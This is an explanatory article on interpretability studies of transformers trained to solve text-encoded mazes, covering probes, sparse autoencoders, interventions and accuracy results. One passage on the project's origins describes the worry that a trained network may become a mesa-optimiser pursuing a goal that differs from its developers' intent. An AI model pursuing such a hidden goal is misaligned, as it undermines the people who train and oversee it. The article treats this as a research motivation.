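# World models inside transformers trained to solve mazes

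## What a world model is and how researchers look for one

In the study of neural networks, a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the network uses to produce its output. The idea attracts most attention when training doesn't seem to require such a representation. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, learns by predicting the next item in a sequence, and in principle it can do so without representing whatever the sequence describes. For example, it might predict chess moves from regularities in the recorded symbols without representing the board.

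Mazes are a small, well-controlled setting for studying world models. Researchers write a maze out as text, train a small transformer to continue the text with the path from a start cell to a target cell, and then examine the numbers inside the network for a representation of the maze. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) reconstructed a maze's layout from the network's internal state at a single point in the text. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found internal components that each represented one passage between two cells, and changed the predicted path by switching these components on or off.

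### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer takes in a list of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In a chatbot, most tokens are words or pieces of words. In the maze models, each grid cell has its own token, and a few other tokens serve as separators. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In the two models that Spies and colleagues analysed, each vector has 512 numbers. Before training, the table contains no information about where cells are, not even that cell (2,3) is next to cell (2,4), so the network has to learn whatever it represents about the grid from the training sequences.

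A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, what one layer writes remains available to later layers unless a layer in between cancels it. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the residual stream to a computer's addressable memory, since different components can write to different subspaces of it and later components can read from them.

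Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. An attention head has two separable parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") sets where the head looks. It turns the current position's vector into a query and every available position's vector into a key, takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the matching entries, then add up), and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Scores of 2 and 0 for two positions, for instance, become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The OV part (for "output" and "value") sets what the head copies. It transforms the vector at each position and adds the weighted sum to the current position's residual stream. If $r_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ places on it, the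 head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

where the matrix $W_{OV}$ stays the same for every input. Researchers can therefore study what a head would copy from a given token without running the network at all.

None of this arithmetic depends on the order of the tokens, so a transformer also needs a positional encoding. One method learns a separate vector for each absolute position and adds it to the embedding. Training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach, which is a problem for inputs longer than the training ones. The other common method, rotary encoding, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

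After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. To generate a path, called a rollout, researchers append the most probable token to the input and run the network again, repeating until it produces an end marker. During training, an optimiser adjusts the embeddings and matrices to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

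### What counts as a world model

High accuracy at this task does not reveal how a network achieves it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet few people would say the table has a model of the game. Errors don't reveal the method either. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan, whose mistakes had led earlier researchers to conclude that its street map was incoherent. They found an accurate map and traced the mistakes to failures in tracking the current position on it. Researchers therefore have to examine a network's internals to find out how it solves the task.

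*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. In their work on mazes, Spies and colleagues follow Millière and Buckner, who define world models as representations that are "structure-preserving" and "causally efficacious". Structure preservation means that relations inside the network mirror relations in the domain. For a maze, the internal state should differ consistently depending on whether two neighbouring cells have an open passage between them, for every pair of neighbours, so that someone with access to the state could redraw the maze. Spies and colleagues add that the representation has to preserve only as much structure as the task demands. Causal efficacy means that the network's output depends on the representation, so changing the internal maze should change the predicted path to match.

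Philosophers of mind have arrived at much the same two conditions, which Beckmann and colleagues call structural isomorphism and exploitation. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a correspondence between a model's internal states and things in the world makes those states representations of the things only if the correspondence also plays an appropriate role in what the model does.

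Li and colleagues set out a more formal definition, and at its core a weaker one. Applied to mazes, it starts with a maze $w$, a procedure $\alpha$ that writes the maze out as tokens, and the first part of the network, $f_1$, which turns those tokens into internal activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function $g$ that recovers a simplified description of the maze, $\varphi(w)$, such as the list of its open passages:

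$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

In practice, the equality only needs to hold approximately. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, typically linear ones for $g$. Without that restriction the definition would be meaningless, because a sufficiently complex $g$ could solve the whole problem itself, and its work would be wrongly attributed to the function being studied.

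Millière and Buckner require a world model to be causal by definition, whereas Li and colleagues treat being causal as a further property that only some world models have. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which researchers had found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That neuron alone meets their basic definition of a world model. The world model is also causal, because the network wrote positive reviews when the researchers fixed the neuron at one value and negative reviews when they fixed it at another.

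To exclude trivial findings, Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same facts from the input, and "emergent" only if no simple function could read them from the output. Mazes meet the second condition because the output path gives no information about most of the passages it does not use. They also meet the first, even though the input text lists every open passage, because a linear function of the text only adds up a separate contribution from each token at its position. Suppose two mazes differ only in one two-by-two block, where the two passages run across in one maze and down in the other. Both texts contain the same cell tokens equally often. The dataset shuffles the order of the passages and of the two cells in each pair, so the function's average over all orderings is the same for both mazes, and no threshold can tell them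 apart every time. If the passages can be read linearly from a network's activations, the network must therefore have processed the text nonlinearly.

Some definitions, such as the one in *Beyond World Models* (2025), also require a world model to include the rules by which states change, which Li and colleagues deliberately leave for later work. This requirement matters less for mazes than for board games, because a maze's walls don't change as the path is traced. Beckmann and colleagues would ask which capacities a network has (representing the environment, keeping track of its position, choosing a direction) rather than whether it has a world model. Their taxi network had these capacities to different degrees, so evidence that a model represents a maze internally should not be taken as evidence of how it picks its route.

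### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A linear probe tests whether a fact can be read off an activation vector. Researchers collect activations from many mazes whose layouts they know, and fit a vector of weights whose dot product with the activation is high when the fact holds and low when it does not. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted such probes for walls, predicting a wall when the dot product exceeded 0.5. Suppose activations had only three numbers and the probe for one wall were (0.6, 0.1, 0.4). An activation of (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) gives 0.48 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.66, so the probe predicts a wall. An activation of (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) gives 0.27, so it predicts an open passage. Researchers then measure how often the probe is right on mazes that were not used to fit it.

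A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the toy example, suppose that all later layers used only the second of the three numbers. Changing the first number from 0.8 to 0.1 would then flip the probe's output from wall to passage without changing the predicted path. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The problem is worse in large networks, because a linear fit over hundreds of dimensions can often find a direction that correlates with a simple fact by accident.

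Probes have another limitation, which is that the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for. If the network divides up the maze in some unexpected way, a probe for walls may pick up a blurred mixture of several things. Sparse autoencoders avoid that assumption. They rest on the hypothesis of superposition, according to which a network packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions and relying on few of them being active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It encodes an activation $x$ as a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and decodes that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

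$$f = \max(0,\; Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df$$

Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term punishes inaccurate reconstruction and the second punishes spreading the description over many or strong features.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is (3, 4). With encoder rows (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −0.1 for each, the three results are −0.1, −0.1 and 4.9. The negative results become zero, which leaves the code (0, 0, 4.9). Decoding gives 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), a squared error of 0.01. At $\lambda$ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.049 and the total loss is 0.059. The code (3, 4, 0) would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its penalty would be 0.07, so training favours the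 single feature. Spies and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ and four features per dimension, which gives 2,048 features for a vector of 512 numbers. Researchers look at what each feature responds to only after training, and some features have no obvious meaning.

A feature that is active whenever a certain passage exists is correlated with that passage, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing an activation partway through a run, letting the remaining layers finish and comparing the output with that of the unedited run. Continuing the example, suppose the later layers score cell A by the first number of the vector and cell B by the second. With (2.94, 3.92), the network gives B a probability of about 73 per cent. Raising the first feature from 0 to 3 changes the vector to (5.94, 3.92), and the network then gives A a probability of 88 per cent. Other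 interventions delete a component or patch in an activation saved from a run on a different input. If a network is completing "The capital of Germany is" and a patch from the corresponding sentence about France makes it answer "Paris", the patched component carried information that the answer depends on.

An edit supports the hypothesis only if the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Almost any large edit will disturb a network, so nonsense output after an edit shows only that the model can be broken. Millière and Buckner also report a criterion from the philosophical literature, that a system which represents something must be able to misrepresent it. An edit that makes a model route its path through a passage the maze does not contain comes close to demonstrating this ability. Failed edits are harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues note, a transformer may write the same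 information into the residual stream at several layers. Changing it at one layer may then have little effect even though the network relies on it.

### Why mazes

The maze project began at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms teams to do AI safety research, and its original subject was search. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, the founding post by tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023), started from the worry that a trained network might contain its own optimiser, a process that searches over possible actions for the ones that best serve some goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers trained for. Such a network is called a mesa-optimiser. One of the team gave an example in the comments. If the target always sat in the top right corner during training, a model might learn to head for that corner, and nobody would notice until the target moved.

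This is difficult to study in a large language model because nobody can say in advance what an internal search would look like or what it would be searching over. With a maze, researchers know the exact layout, so they can check every claim about what the network represents. They can also set the difficulty through the size of the grid, the number of forks and whether there are loops, and can test a model on mazes unlike its training ones to see whether it has learned a method or a collection of shortcuts. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, the team's proposal for a later round of the camp, also says that tests are far easier to write for mazes than for chess, but that methods developed on toy models are hard to apply to large ones.

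Solving mazes probably also requires some looking ahead. In a maze without loops, a solver can recover from a wrong turn only by backtracking, and the training paths never backtrack. The correct step at a fork therefore depends on what lies many cells further on. A path can easily have more steps than the network has layers, so tracing it one cell per layer would not be enough. For this reason, the team thought that a robust solver needs some kind of internal search, but they also found it fairly plausible that their models would learn no systematic search and would rely on heuristics, such as memorised solutions to recurring maze patterns.

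A network of that second sort could still contain a world model, as the founding post noted. Knowing where the walls are is a separate ability from working out a route between them, and the maze experiments have been much more successful at finding the first ability than the second.

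## How a maze becomes text and how well the models solve it

The mazes in both studies come from maze-dataset, a Python library that the project team wrote because existing maze generators gave them too little control and no easy way to turn a maze into text. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze as a square grid of cells, called a lattice, and a set of connections, which are open passages between neighbouring cells. Neighbouring cells without a connection have a wall between them. A 6×6 lattice has 60 pairs of neighbouring cells, so a maze of that size can be described by 60 yes-or-no values.

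### Generating the mazes

The main generator is a randomized depth-first search. The code in maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* starts from a lattice with no connections and picks a random cell. It opens a connection to a random unvisited neighbour, moves there and repeats. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, the code returns to the most recent cell that still has one and continues until it has visited every cell.

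Every new connection leads into a cell that had none before, so the maze has no loops and is what mathematicians call a tree. A full n×n maze therefore has exactly n² − 1 connections, or 35 on a 6×6 lattice. Only one route between any two cells never doubles back, so each maze has a single correct answer.

To make forkless mazes, the same code drops each cell from its list of places to return to once it moves on, so it stops at the first dead end. This produces one winding corridor, which may leave much of the lattice empty. A third type starts as an ordinary depth-first maze, then gives every pair of neighbouring cells an extra 10 per cent chance of being connected. On a 6×6 lattice, the search leaves 25 pairs walled off, so this step opens 2.5 more passages on average, each of which creates a loop.

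The library sets each task by picking two different cells at random from the connected part of the maze and finding a shortest path between them with A*, a standard search algorithm. A maze with loops can have several shortest paths, but the library records only the one A* returns, so a model that outputs another gets no credit for an exact match.

### Writing the maze as text

The library names each cell's token by row and column, counting from zero, so (1,2) is the third cell of the second row. A connection takes four tokens: one cell, a connector, the other cell and a semicolon. The full list of connections is the adjacency list. The origin, the target and the path follow it, each between an opening and a closing marker.

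The maze below is a handmade illustration. It is a valid tree, but the library's depth-first search could not have produced it. That search never starts in the bottom row, and it backs out of a cell only when the cell has no unvisited neighbours, so it would not leave three dead ends side by side.

```
(0,0)───(0,1)───(0,2)
                  │
(1,0)───(1,1)───(1,2)
  │       │       │
(2,0)   (2,1)   (2,2)
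```

The origin is (0,0) and the target is (2,0). After shuffling, the adjacency list might read:

```
(1,1) ↔ (2,1) ;  (0,1) ↔ (0,0) ;  (1,2) ↔ (0,2) ;  (1,0) ↔ (2,0) ;
(0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;  (2,2) ↔ (1,2) ;  (1,1) ↔ (1,0) ;  (1,2) ↔ (1,1) ;
```

The whole training sequence has 49 tokens:

| Part | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list | opening marker, 8 connections of 4 tokens each, closing marker | 34 |
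| Origin | opening marker, (0,0), closing marker | 3 |
| Target | opening marker, (2,0), closing marker | 3 |
| Path | opening marker, (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0), closing marker | 9 |

If the first marker is position 0, the semicolons fall at positions 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 32. At each semicolon the network has just read one complete connection, and much of the later analysis focuses on these positions. The order of the list does not indicate the route. In this example, the six connections along the path are the 2nd, 5th, 3rd, 8th, 7th and 4th items.

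To test a model, Spies and colleagues supply the first 41 tokens, up to and including the marker that opens the path, and let the model generate the rest. Most of these predictions are easy, because the first cell is a copy of the origin and a corridor allows only one next cell. The path reaches forks at (1,2), where the options are (1,1) and (2,2), and at (1,1), where they are (1,0) and (2,1). At each fork, both options are equally far from the target, (2,0), if walls are ignored, so heading towards the target doesn't determine the choice.

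Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) count more than 5.8 million formats in which their *maze-dataset* library can now write a maze as text. They included this variety because transformers can be quite sensitive to the exact form of their input. Some findings about the maze models may therefore be specific to the format above.

### The four models

Researchers have studied four models in detail. Ivanitskiy and colleagues examined two of them, which they nicknamed hallway and jirpy. They trained hallway on 3 million forkless mazes, where the only real decision is which way to start. They trained jirpy on 5 million mazes of varying size with many forks, and chose it because it was their best model on complex mazes. Jirpy's training objective covered only the path tokens, while hallway's covered the whole sequence, including the shuffled adjacency list, most of which is unpredictable.

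Spies and colleagues chose Stan and Terry from a large sweep of training runs. Stan was the most accurate model with learned positional encodings, and Terry was the most accurate with rotary ones. Both trained on 5×5 mazes that fill their grid and 6×6 mazes that fill theirs only sparsely, all placed within a 7×7 lattice. The training data therefore included the token for every cell of the lattice but no full 7×7 maze. Stan's maze-solving accuracy is 96.6 per cent and Terry's is 94.3 per cent.

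| Model | Vector size | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters | Training mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hallway | 128 | 6 | 4 | about 1.2 million | forkless |
| jirpy | 256 | 12 | 16 | about 9.6 million | varied sizes, with forks |
| Stan | 512 | 6 | 8 | 19,225,660 | full 5×5, sparse 6×6 |
| Terry | 512 | 6 | 4 | 18,963,516 | full 5×5, sparse 6×6 |

The parameter counts for hallway and jirpy come from the body text of the 2023 paper. Its appendix swaps the two figures, which must be a mistake, because a standard transformer layer with vectors of size d has about 12d² parameters (four d×d matrices in attention and the equivalent of eight in the feed-forward network). That gives 12 × 128² × 6 ≈ 1.18 million for hallway and 12 × 256² × 12 ≈ 9.44 million for jirpy. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues about the same work,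 also gives hallway the smaller figure. Stan and Terry differ by 262,144 parameters, exactly the size of Stan's table of learned positions (512 vectors of 512 numbers).

### Reaching the target through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested hallway and jirpy on 256 unseen mazes of each kind and scored the rollouts in three ways. A rollout reaches the target if its last cell is the target. It is valid if every step follows a connection, even when the path doubles back on itself. It is exactly right if it matches the shortest path. They also tested single-token predictions by giving a model the correct path up to some point and checking the next token.

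| | jirpy, depth-first 6×6 | jirpy, depth-first 7×7 | hallway, forkless 6×6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached | 99.2% | 98.4% | 87.1% |
| Valid | 84.0% | 29.7% | 54.3% |
| Exactly right | 82.4% | 29.3% | 38.3% |
| First step after the origin | 86.7% | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| Random cell between origin and target | 99.2% | 88.7% | 97.3% |

On 6×6 mazes, jirpy almost always ended its path on the target, but it was exactly right only 82.4 per cent of the time. At least 15 in every 100 rollouts must therefore have reached the target using an illegal step, and on 7×7 mazes at least 68 in 100 must have done so. Some of these steps go through a wall to a neighbouring cell, and others jump from partway along the path straight to the target.

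In the 3×3 illustration, a rollout of this sort is (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0). It takes a wrong turn at (1,1) into the dead end at (2,1), then passes through the wall to the target at (2,0). It counts as reaching the target but fails the other two tests. A rollout that backed out of the dead end to (1,1) and continued through (1,0) would be valid but not exactly right. Jirpy very rarely produced such rollouts. On 6×6 mazes, its valid rollouts outnumbered its exactly right ones by 1.6 percentage points, or 4 mazes out of 256.

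The training data partly explain this. Every training path ends on the target, which appears in the input as a single token, so a model can learn to finish there by copying that token. The training paths also never backtrack, so they contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

Wall-crossing is weak evidence about whether a model represents the walls. A model with a perfect internal map might still choose the wrong branch because it can't work out which one contains the target, and then step through a wall because its training didn't cover that situation. A model with a poor map would make similar mistakes. Decoding the walls from the activations is one way to distinguish the two cases.

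### Why the first step is the hardest

In every column of the table, the score is much lower for the first step after the origin than for a random cell further along. On 6×6 mazes, jirpy got the first step wrong 13.3 per cent of the time, and 17.6 per cent of its rollouts were not exactly right, so errors at this step could account for about three-quarters of the failed rollouts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found that jirpy's accuracy was roughly the same for short and long paths, which is consistent with mistakes coming mostly at the start rather than building up with each step.

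The first step is hard because the model has no previous cell to rule out. In the middle of a corridor, the path came from one of the two directions, so only the other remains. At the origin both are open, unless the origin is at one end of the corridor. If the illustration began at (0,2) instead of (0,0), the model would have to choose between (0,1), which leads to a dead end, and (1,2), which leads to the target. In a forkless maze with L cells, guessing the first step succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/L, or 60 per cent for ten cells. At 71.5 per cent, hallway did only somewhat better.

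Later forks pose the same problem, but it is hard to see in the score for random path cells because most of those cells are in corridors.

The way the models learn may make these decisions even harder. During training, a model predicts each token of the path given all the correct earlier tokens. In the 3×3 illustration, eight tokens follow the marker that opens the path, and six of them require only copying, following a corridor or recognising that the path has ended. Once the model has seen that the path goes from (1,2) to (1,1), it no longer needs the reasoning behind that step.

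Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. They trained transformers to find paths through simple graphs (networks of points and links) in which every step but the first could be read off from the step before. The models learned the easy steps and failed on the first one. Models trained without seeing the correct earlier steps did learn the first step, which is good evidence that the correct answers in the input had kept the other models from learning it. The effect can only be partial in mazes, since jirpy gets the first step right in 86.7 per cent of 6×6 mazes.

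In a rollout, the model has to build on its own earlier tokens instead. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the result as a cascade in which the model fails at the difficult early token and then continues from a kind of input it never saw in training. A rollout that crosses a wall fits that description well.

Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, measured how much next-token training limits performance on larger mazes. They generated depth-first mazes with the method from maze-dataset and trained 8-million-parameter models on 100,000 mazes of each size. They tested each model on unseen mazes of the same size and counted only exact matches. Models trained to predict the next token solved every 5×5 maze, but only 45.2 per cent of 10×10 mazes, 20.6 per cent of 20×20 mazes and 18.8 per cent of 30×30 mazes.

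Nolte and colleagues also trained models of the same size with a different objective. They hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere in the sequence, and trained the models to fill them in from the rest. The models sometimes had to predict a cell far along the path without seeing the steps that lead to it. They solved every maze up to 20×20 and 93.8 per cent of those at 30×30.

Transformers of this size can therefore solve large mazes, and the usual training objective is probably a major reason why the next-token models do badly. The two sets of models also differed in architecture, but when the researchers tried the other architecture with next-token training, it did worse, so architecture is unlikely to explain the gap.

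### Mazes with longer descriptions

Nolte and colleagues tested their models on mazes of the size used in training. Spies and colleagues also tested every model in their sweep on mazes with more connections than any in training, and so with longer adjacency lists. Only models with rotary encodings generalised to these mazes. Stan, which uses learned positional encodings, failed, although it had scored higher than Terry on mazes with lists of the usual length.

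Stan probably struggles with connection lists longer than those in training because of how its position vectors were trained. The vectors for positions beyond the longest training list were either never trained or only ever used with endpoints and path cells, so Stan had no chance to learn to read connections there. The table itself is large enough, with room for 512 positions. A full 7×7 maze has 48 connections, which take 192 tokens, and the markers, endpoints and longest possible path bring the sequence to at most 251. Rotary encoding avoids the problem of unfamiliar positions because the two cells of a connection are always one and three tokens before its semicolon, wherever the connection appears in the list.

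Jirpy got 82.4 per cent of 6×6 mazes exactly right but only 29.3 per cent of 7×7 mazes, and the same problem may explain part of the drop. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that jirpy never trained on mazes that were densely connected beyond a 6×6 area. But a denser maze also has a longer adjacency list, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from their results.

Unusually short inputs may also cause trouble. Forkless mazes have short adjacency lists and should be the easiest to solve, yet jirpy was exactly right on only 38.7 per cent of them at 6×6. At 7×7, where the corridors can be longer, it was exactly right on 52.7 per cent. The poster on hallway and jirpy reports that the team's later models with relative position encodings generalise much better to mazes longer or shorter than those in training.

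## Decoding the whole maze with linear probes

A maze model's untrained embeddings contain no spatial information, so the model has to learn which cells are neighbours before it can represent which cells are connected. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared the cells' embeddings after training and found a spatial layout.

They used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences along each axis. On the lattice, (1,2) and (2,4) are a distance of three apart. In the hallway model, the distance between two cells' embeddings is a sum of 128 differences, one for each number in the vector. Over short distances the two measures rose together, so cells close together on the lattice also had similar embeddings.

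### Where the layout comes from

Ivanitskiy and colleagues argue that closeness in the text is not enough to explain this layout, because the adjacency list is shuffled. Two entries at random places in a list of 35 are on average 12 entries, or 48 tokens, apart, whichever cells they mention. If the library instead listed connections row by row, the entries for (2,3) would usually sit beside those for (2,4), and a network that learned only which tokens occur close together would end up with similar vectors for both.

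That is slightly overstated, because shuffling reorders the connections but never splits one. The two cells of a connection are always neighbours and two tokens apart. In full 6×6 mazes, 35 of the 60 pairs of neighbouring cells are connected (about 58 per cent), and cells that aren't neighbours never are. After a cell and a connector, the next token therefore has to be one of at most four cells. Hallway's training objective covered the adjacency list, so learning this directly lowered its training error.

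Training on pairs like these can be enough to produce a whole map. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers to memorise a fixed graph one link at a time. The embeddings came to reflect the overall shape of the graph, including the distances between nodes that never occurred together in training. A lookup table of links would have met the training objective just as well, so it is unclear why the models learned the graph's shape.

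In a simpler two-layer model, they traced the effect to a bias towards the graph's smoothest patterns, whose values change least between neighbouring nodes. For four cells in a row, the smoothest pattern that isn't constant is 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, which works as a coordinate along the row. A similar pattern runs down the columns, and together the two patterns give each cell's position in the grid.

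*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives a related result for words such as month names. If the chance of two words occurring together depends only on the distance between them, the main directions of their embeddings form waves of different lengths. Maze cells roughly meet that condition, except at the edge of the lattice. Waves would also fit the finding that the two distances agree only at short range, because the distance between vectors built from several waves grows quickly at first and then levels off.

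This layout describes only the lattice, not the walls of any particular maze. An embedding depends only on its token, so (2,3) starts with the same vector whether or not a wall separates it from (2,4). The network has to combine information from several tokens to determine where the walls are in a given maze.

### One probe for every wall

Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for the walls by training linear probes on the residual stream at the token that marks the start of the path. They trained a separate probe for each layer, cell and direction, which predicts a wall when its output exceeds 0.5. A 6×6 lattice needs 144 probes per layer, or 1,728 for jirpy's 12 layers. All 144 probes for a layer take the same 256 numbers as input.

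A wall is a missing connection, as tilmanr and colleagues put it, so the probes have to detect that a connection is absent from the text. A linear probe can do this. For example, the marker's activation might always contain a constant part on which the probe for a certain wall scores 1, and reading the corresponding connection might add a part on which the same probe scores −1. The total is then 1 when the connection is missing and 0 when it is present, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

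Ivanitskiy and colleagues chose this marker because it is the last token of the prompt, so attention can bring it information about the whole maze, the origin and the target. The token's vector also has plenty of room for the maze, since a 6×6 maze needs only 60 yes-or-no values.

An attention head at the marker could combine those values by addition. Suppose an earlier layer has left a distinctive vector at the end of each connection. If the head spread its weight evenly over all 35 of these positions, it would add one thirty-fifth of each vector to the marker's residual stream. If the vectors point in sufficiently different directions, a probe aligned with one of them would give a different score depending on whether that connection was in the list. Shuffling the list would not change the sum.

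Finding a map of the maze at the marker is a little surprising, because the next token only copies the origin and the first decision that requires the maze comes one token later. If the marker does hold a map, either later positions use it or it is a by-product of computations used elsewhere in the network.

### How accurate the reconstruction is

Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured the accuracy of jirpy's probes on 15,000 mazes, averaging over all cells and directions. Accuracy was highest at layer 2, where it exceeded 90 per cent, and fell in later layers. The early peak fits the mechanism described above, in which one layer combines the two cells of each connection and the next gathers the connections at the marker.

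Probe accuracy may fall in the later layers because they convert the maze into a form that a linear probe can't read, rather than because the network discards it. Decodability is also a poor guide to where information has its effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, the parts of the image containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, those parts no longer influenced the answer, even though probes could read the count from them accurately.

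The average also overstates how well the probes decode the maze. The outer boundary is always walled, so a probe for an outer wall can score 100 per cent by always predicting a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that this applies to one of the four probes for an edge cell and two of the four for a corner cell. On a 6×6 lattice, that is 24 of the 144 probes. The remaining 120 cover the 60 possible inner passages twice, once from each side.

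The size of the effect is easy to work out for full 6×6 mazes:

| Average over all 144 probes | Accuracy on inner passages | Passages wrong per maze, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3% (guessing that every inner passage is open) | 58.3% | 25 |
| 80% | 76% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 88% | 7.2 |
| 95% | 94% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.7 |

An average accuracy of 90 per cent is far better than guessing, but it leaves about seven mistakes in each maze. The examples that Ivanitskiy and colleagues drew at layer 2, which their poster describes as "not cherry-picked", use different colours for walls that the probes missed and walls that they predicted where there were none. The claim that a single token yields a faithful reconstruction of the entire maze is fair for the overall layout, but at 90 per cent accuracy the probes would reconstruct almost no maze perfectly.

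If jirpy's only information about the maze were a map with 88 per cent of its inner passages right, and the errors were independent, it would misread at least one passage along a ten-step path 72 per cent of the time. In fact it got 82.4 per cent of 6×6 mazes exactly right. Unless the probes' average accuracy was close to 99 per cent, jirpy must have had better information than they recovered. Some of it may be in a form that linear probes miss. Jirpy may also look up connections in the adjacency list, which remains available to every token of the path. In that case, the probes' mistakes would do little to explain why jirpy's rollouts sometimes cross walls.

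### Good models without a decodable maze

Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed a large group of models, of which Jirpy was the best at solving mazes and had the most accurate probes. Among the models that solved mazes well and had probe accuracy above 90 per cent, four-fifths had their most accurate probes at layer 2 and the rest at layer 3. In models that solved mazes badly, the most accurate probes were often in later layers, and probe accuracy never exceeded 80 per cent.

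Some models performed well even though linear probes could not decode the maze from them, but the probes could decode it from all the best models. Of the settings the researchers varied, only residual stream size and training length seemed to correlate with better performance, and both correlations were too weak to support firm conclusions.

If linear probes can't decode the maze from a model that solves mazes well, the model might store the maze in a nonlinear form or spread it over many positions so that no single token contains all of it. It might also never assemble a map, and instead look up the current cell's connected neighbours in the adjacency list at each step and choose between them. Linear probes on one token can't distinguish these possibilities, so a negative result at the path marker is weak evidence that a model lacks any world model.

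In the clearest negative case, probes on hallway found no clear linear representation of the maze at any stage of training, even though its embeddings have the spatial layout described above. The poster attributes this to the task, because hallway only had to follow paths while jirpy had to solve mazes. This is plausible because a model can follow a corridor by looking up the current cell's connections, without knowing anything about the rest of the maze.

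The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task, however, because the two models also differ in size, number of training mazes and training objective. Hallway's narrower residual stream also gives a probe fewer numbers to work with. A cleaner test would train two copies of jirpy in the same way, one on forkless mazes and one on mazes with forks.

### The maze becomes decodable as performance improves

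If a model uses its internal maze to find paths, the maze should appear at about the time the model becomes good at finding them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested this by fitting new probes to saved copies of hallway and jirpy from different points in training. In jirpy, the probes improved most during the same periods in which the model's performance improved most sharply. The workshop paper on the same work, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), also reports that the representations formed together with a sharp increase in generalisation, meaning performance on unseen mazes.

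They compare these jumps to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises abruptly during training. Earlier research had linked grokking to networks forming structured representations that let them solve their task in a general way, and they suspect something similar happened in jirpy.

They call the result "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation plays a causal role, which seems about right. The test could have counted against a causal role, since the representation could hardly have caused the improvement if the maze had become decodable long after jirpy learned to solve mazes. But a network acquires many abilities during a period of rapid learning. For example, learning to pair up the two cells of each connection might improve both the probes and the paths, even if the path tokens got their information directly from the list and not from the map at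 the marker.

### Why a readable maze may not be a used one

All of this evidence is correlational. The layer, sweep and training results show that accurate probes and accurate paths tend to occur together, but none of these experiments changed the model's internal map to see whether the path would change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that an accurate probe may be responding to something that correlates with the fact it is meant to detect. Mazes contain many such correlations. For example, every cell in a full maze has at least one connection, so if three sides of a cell are walled, the fourth must be open. A probe for one wall could therefore do fairly well by responding to the walls around it.

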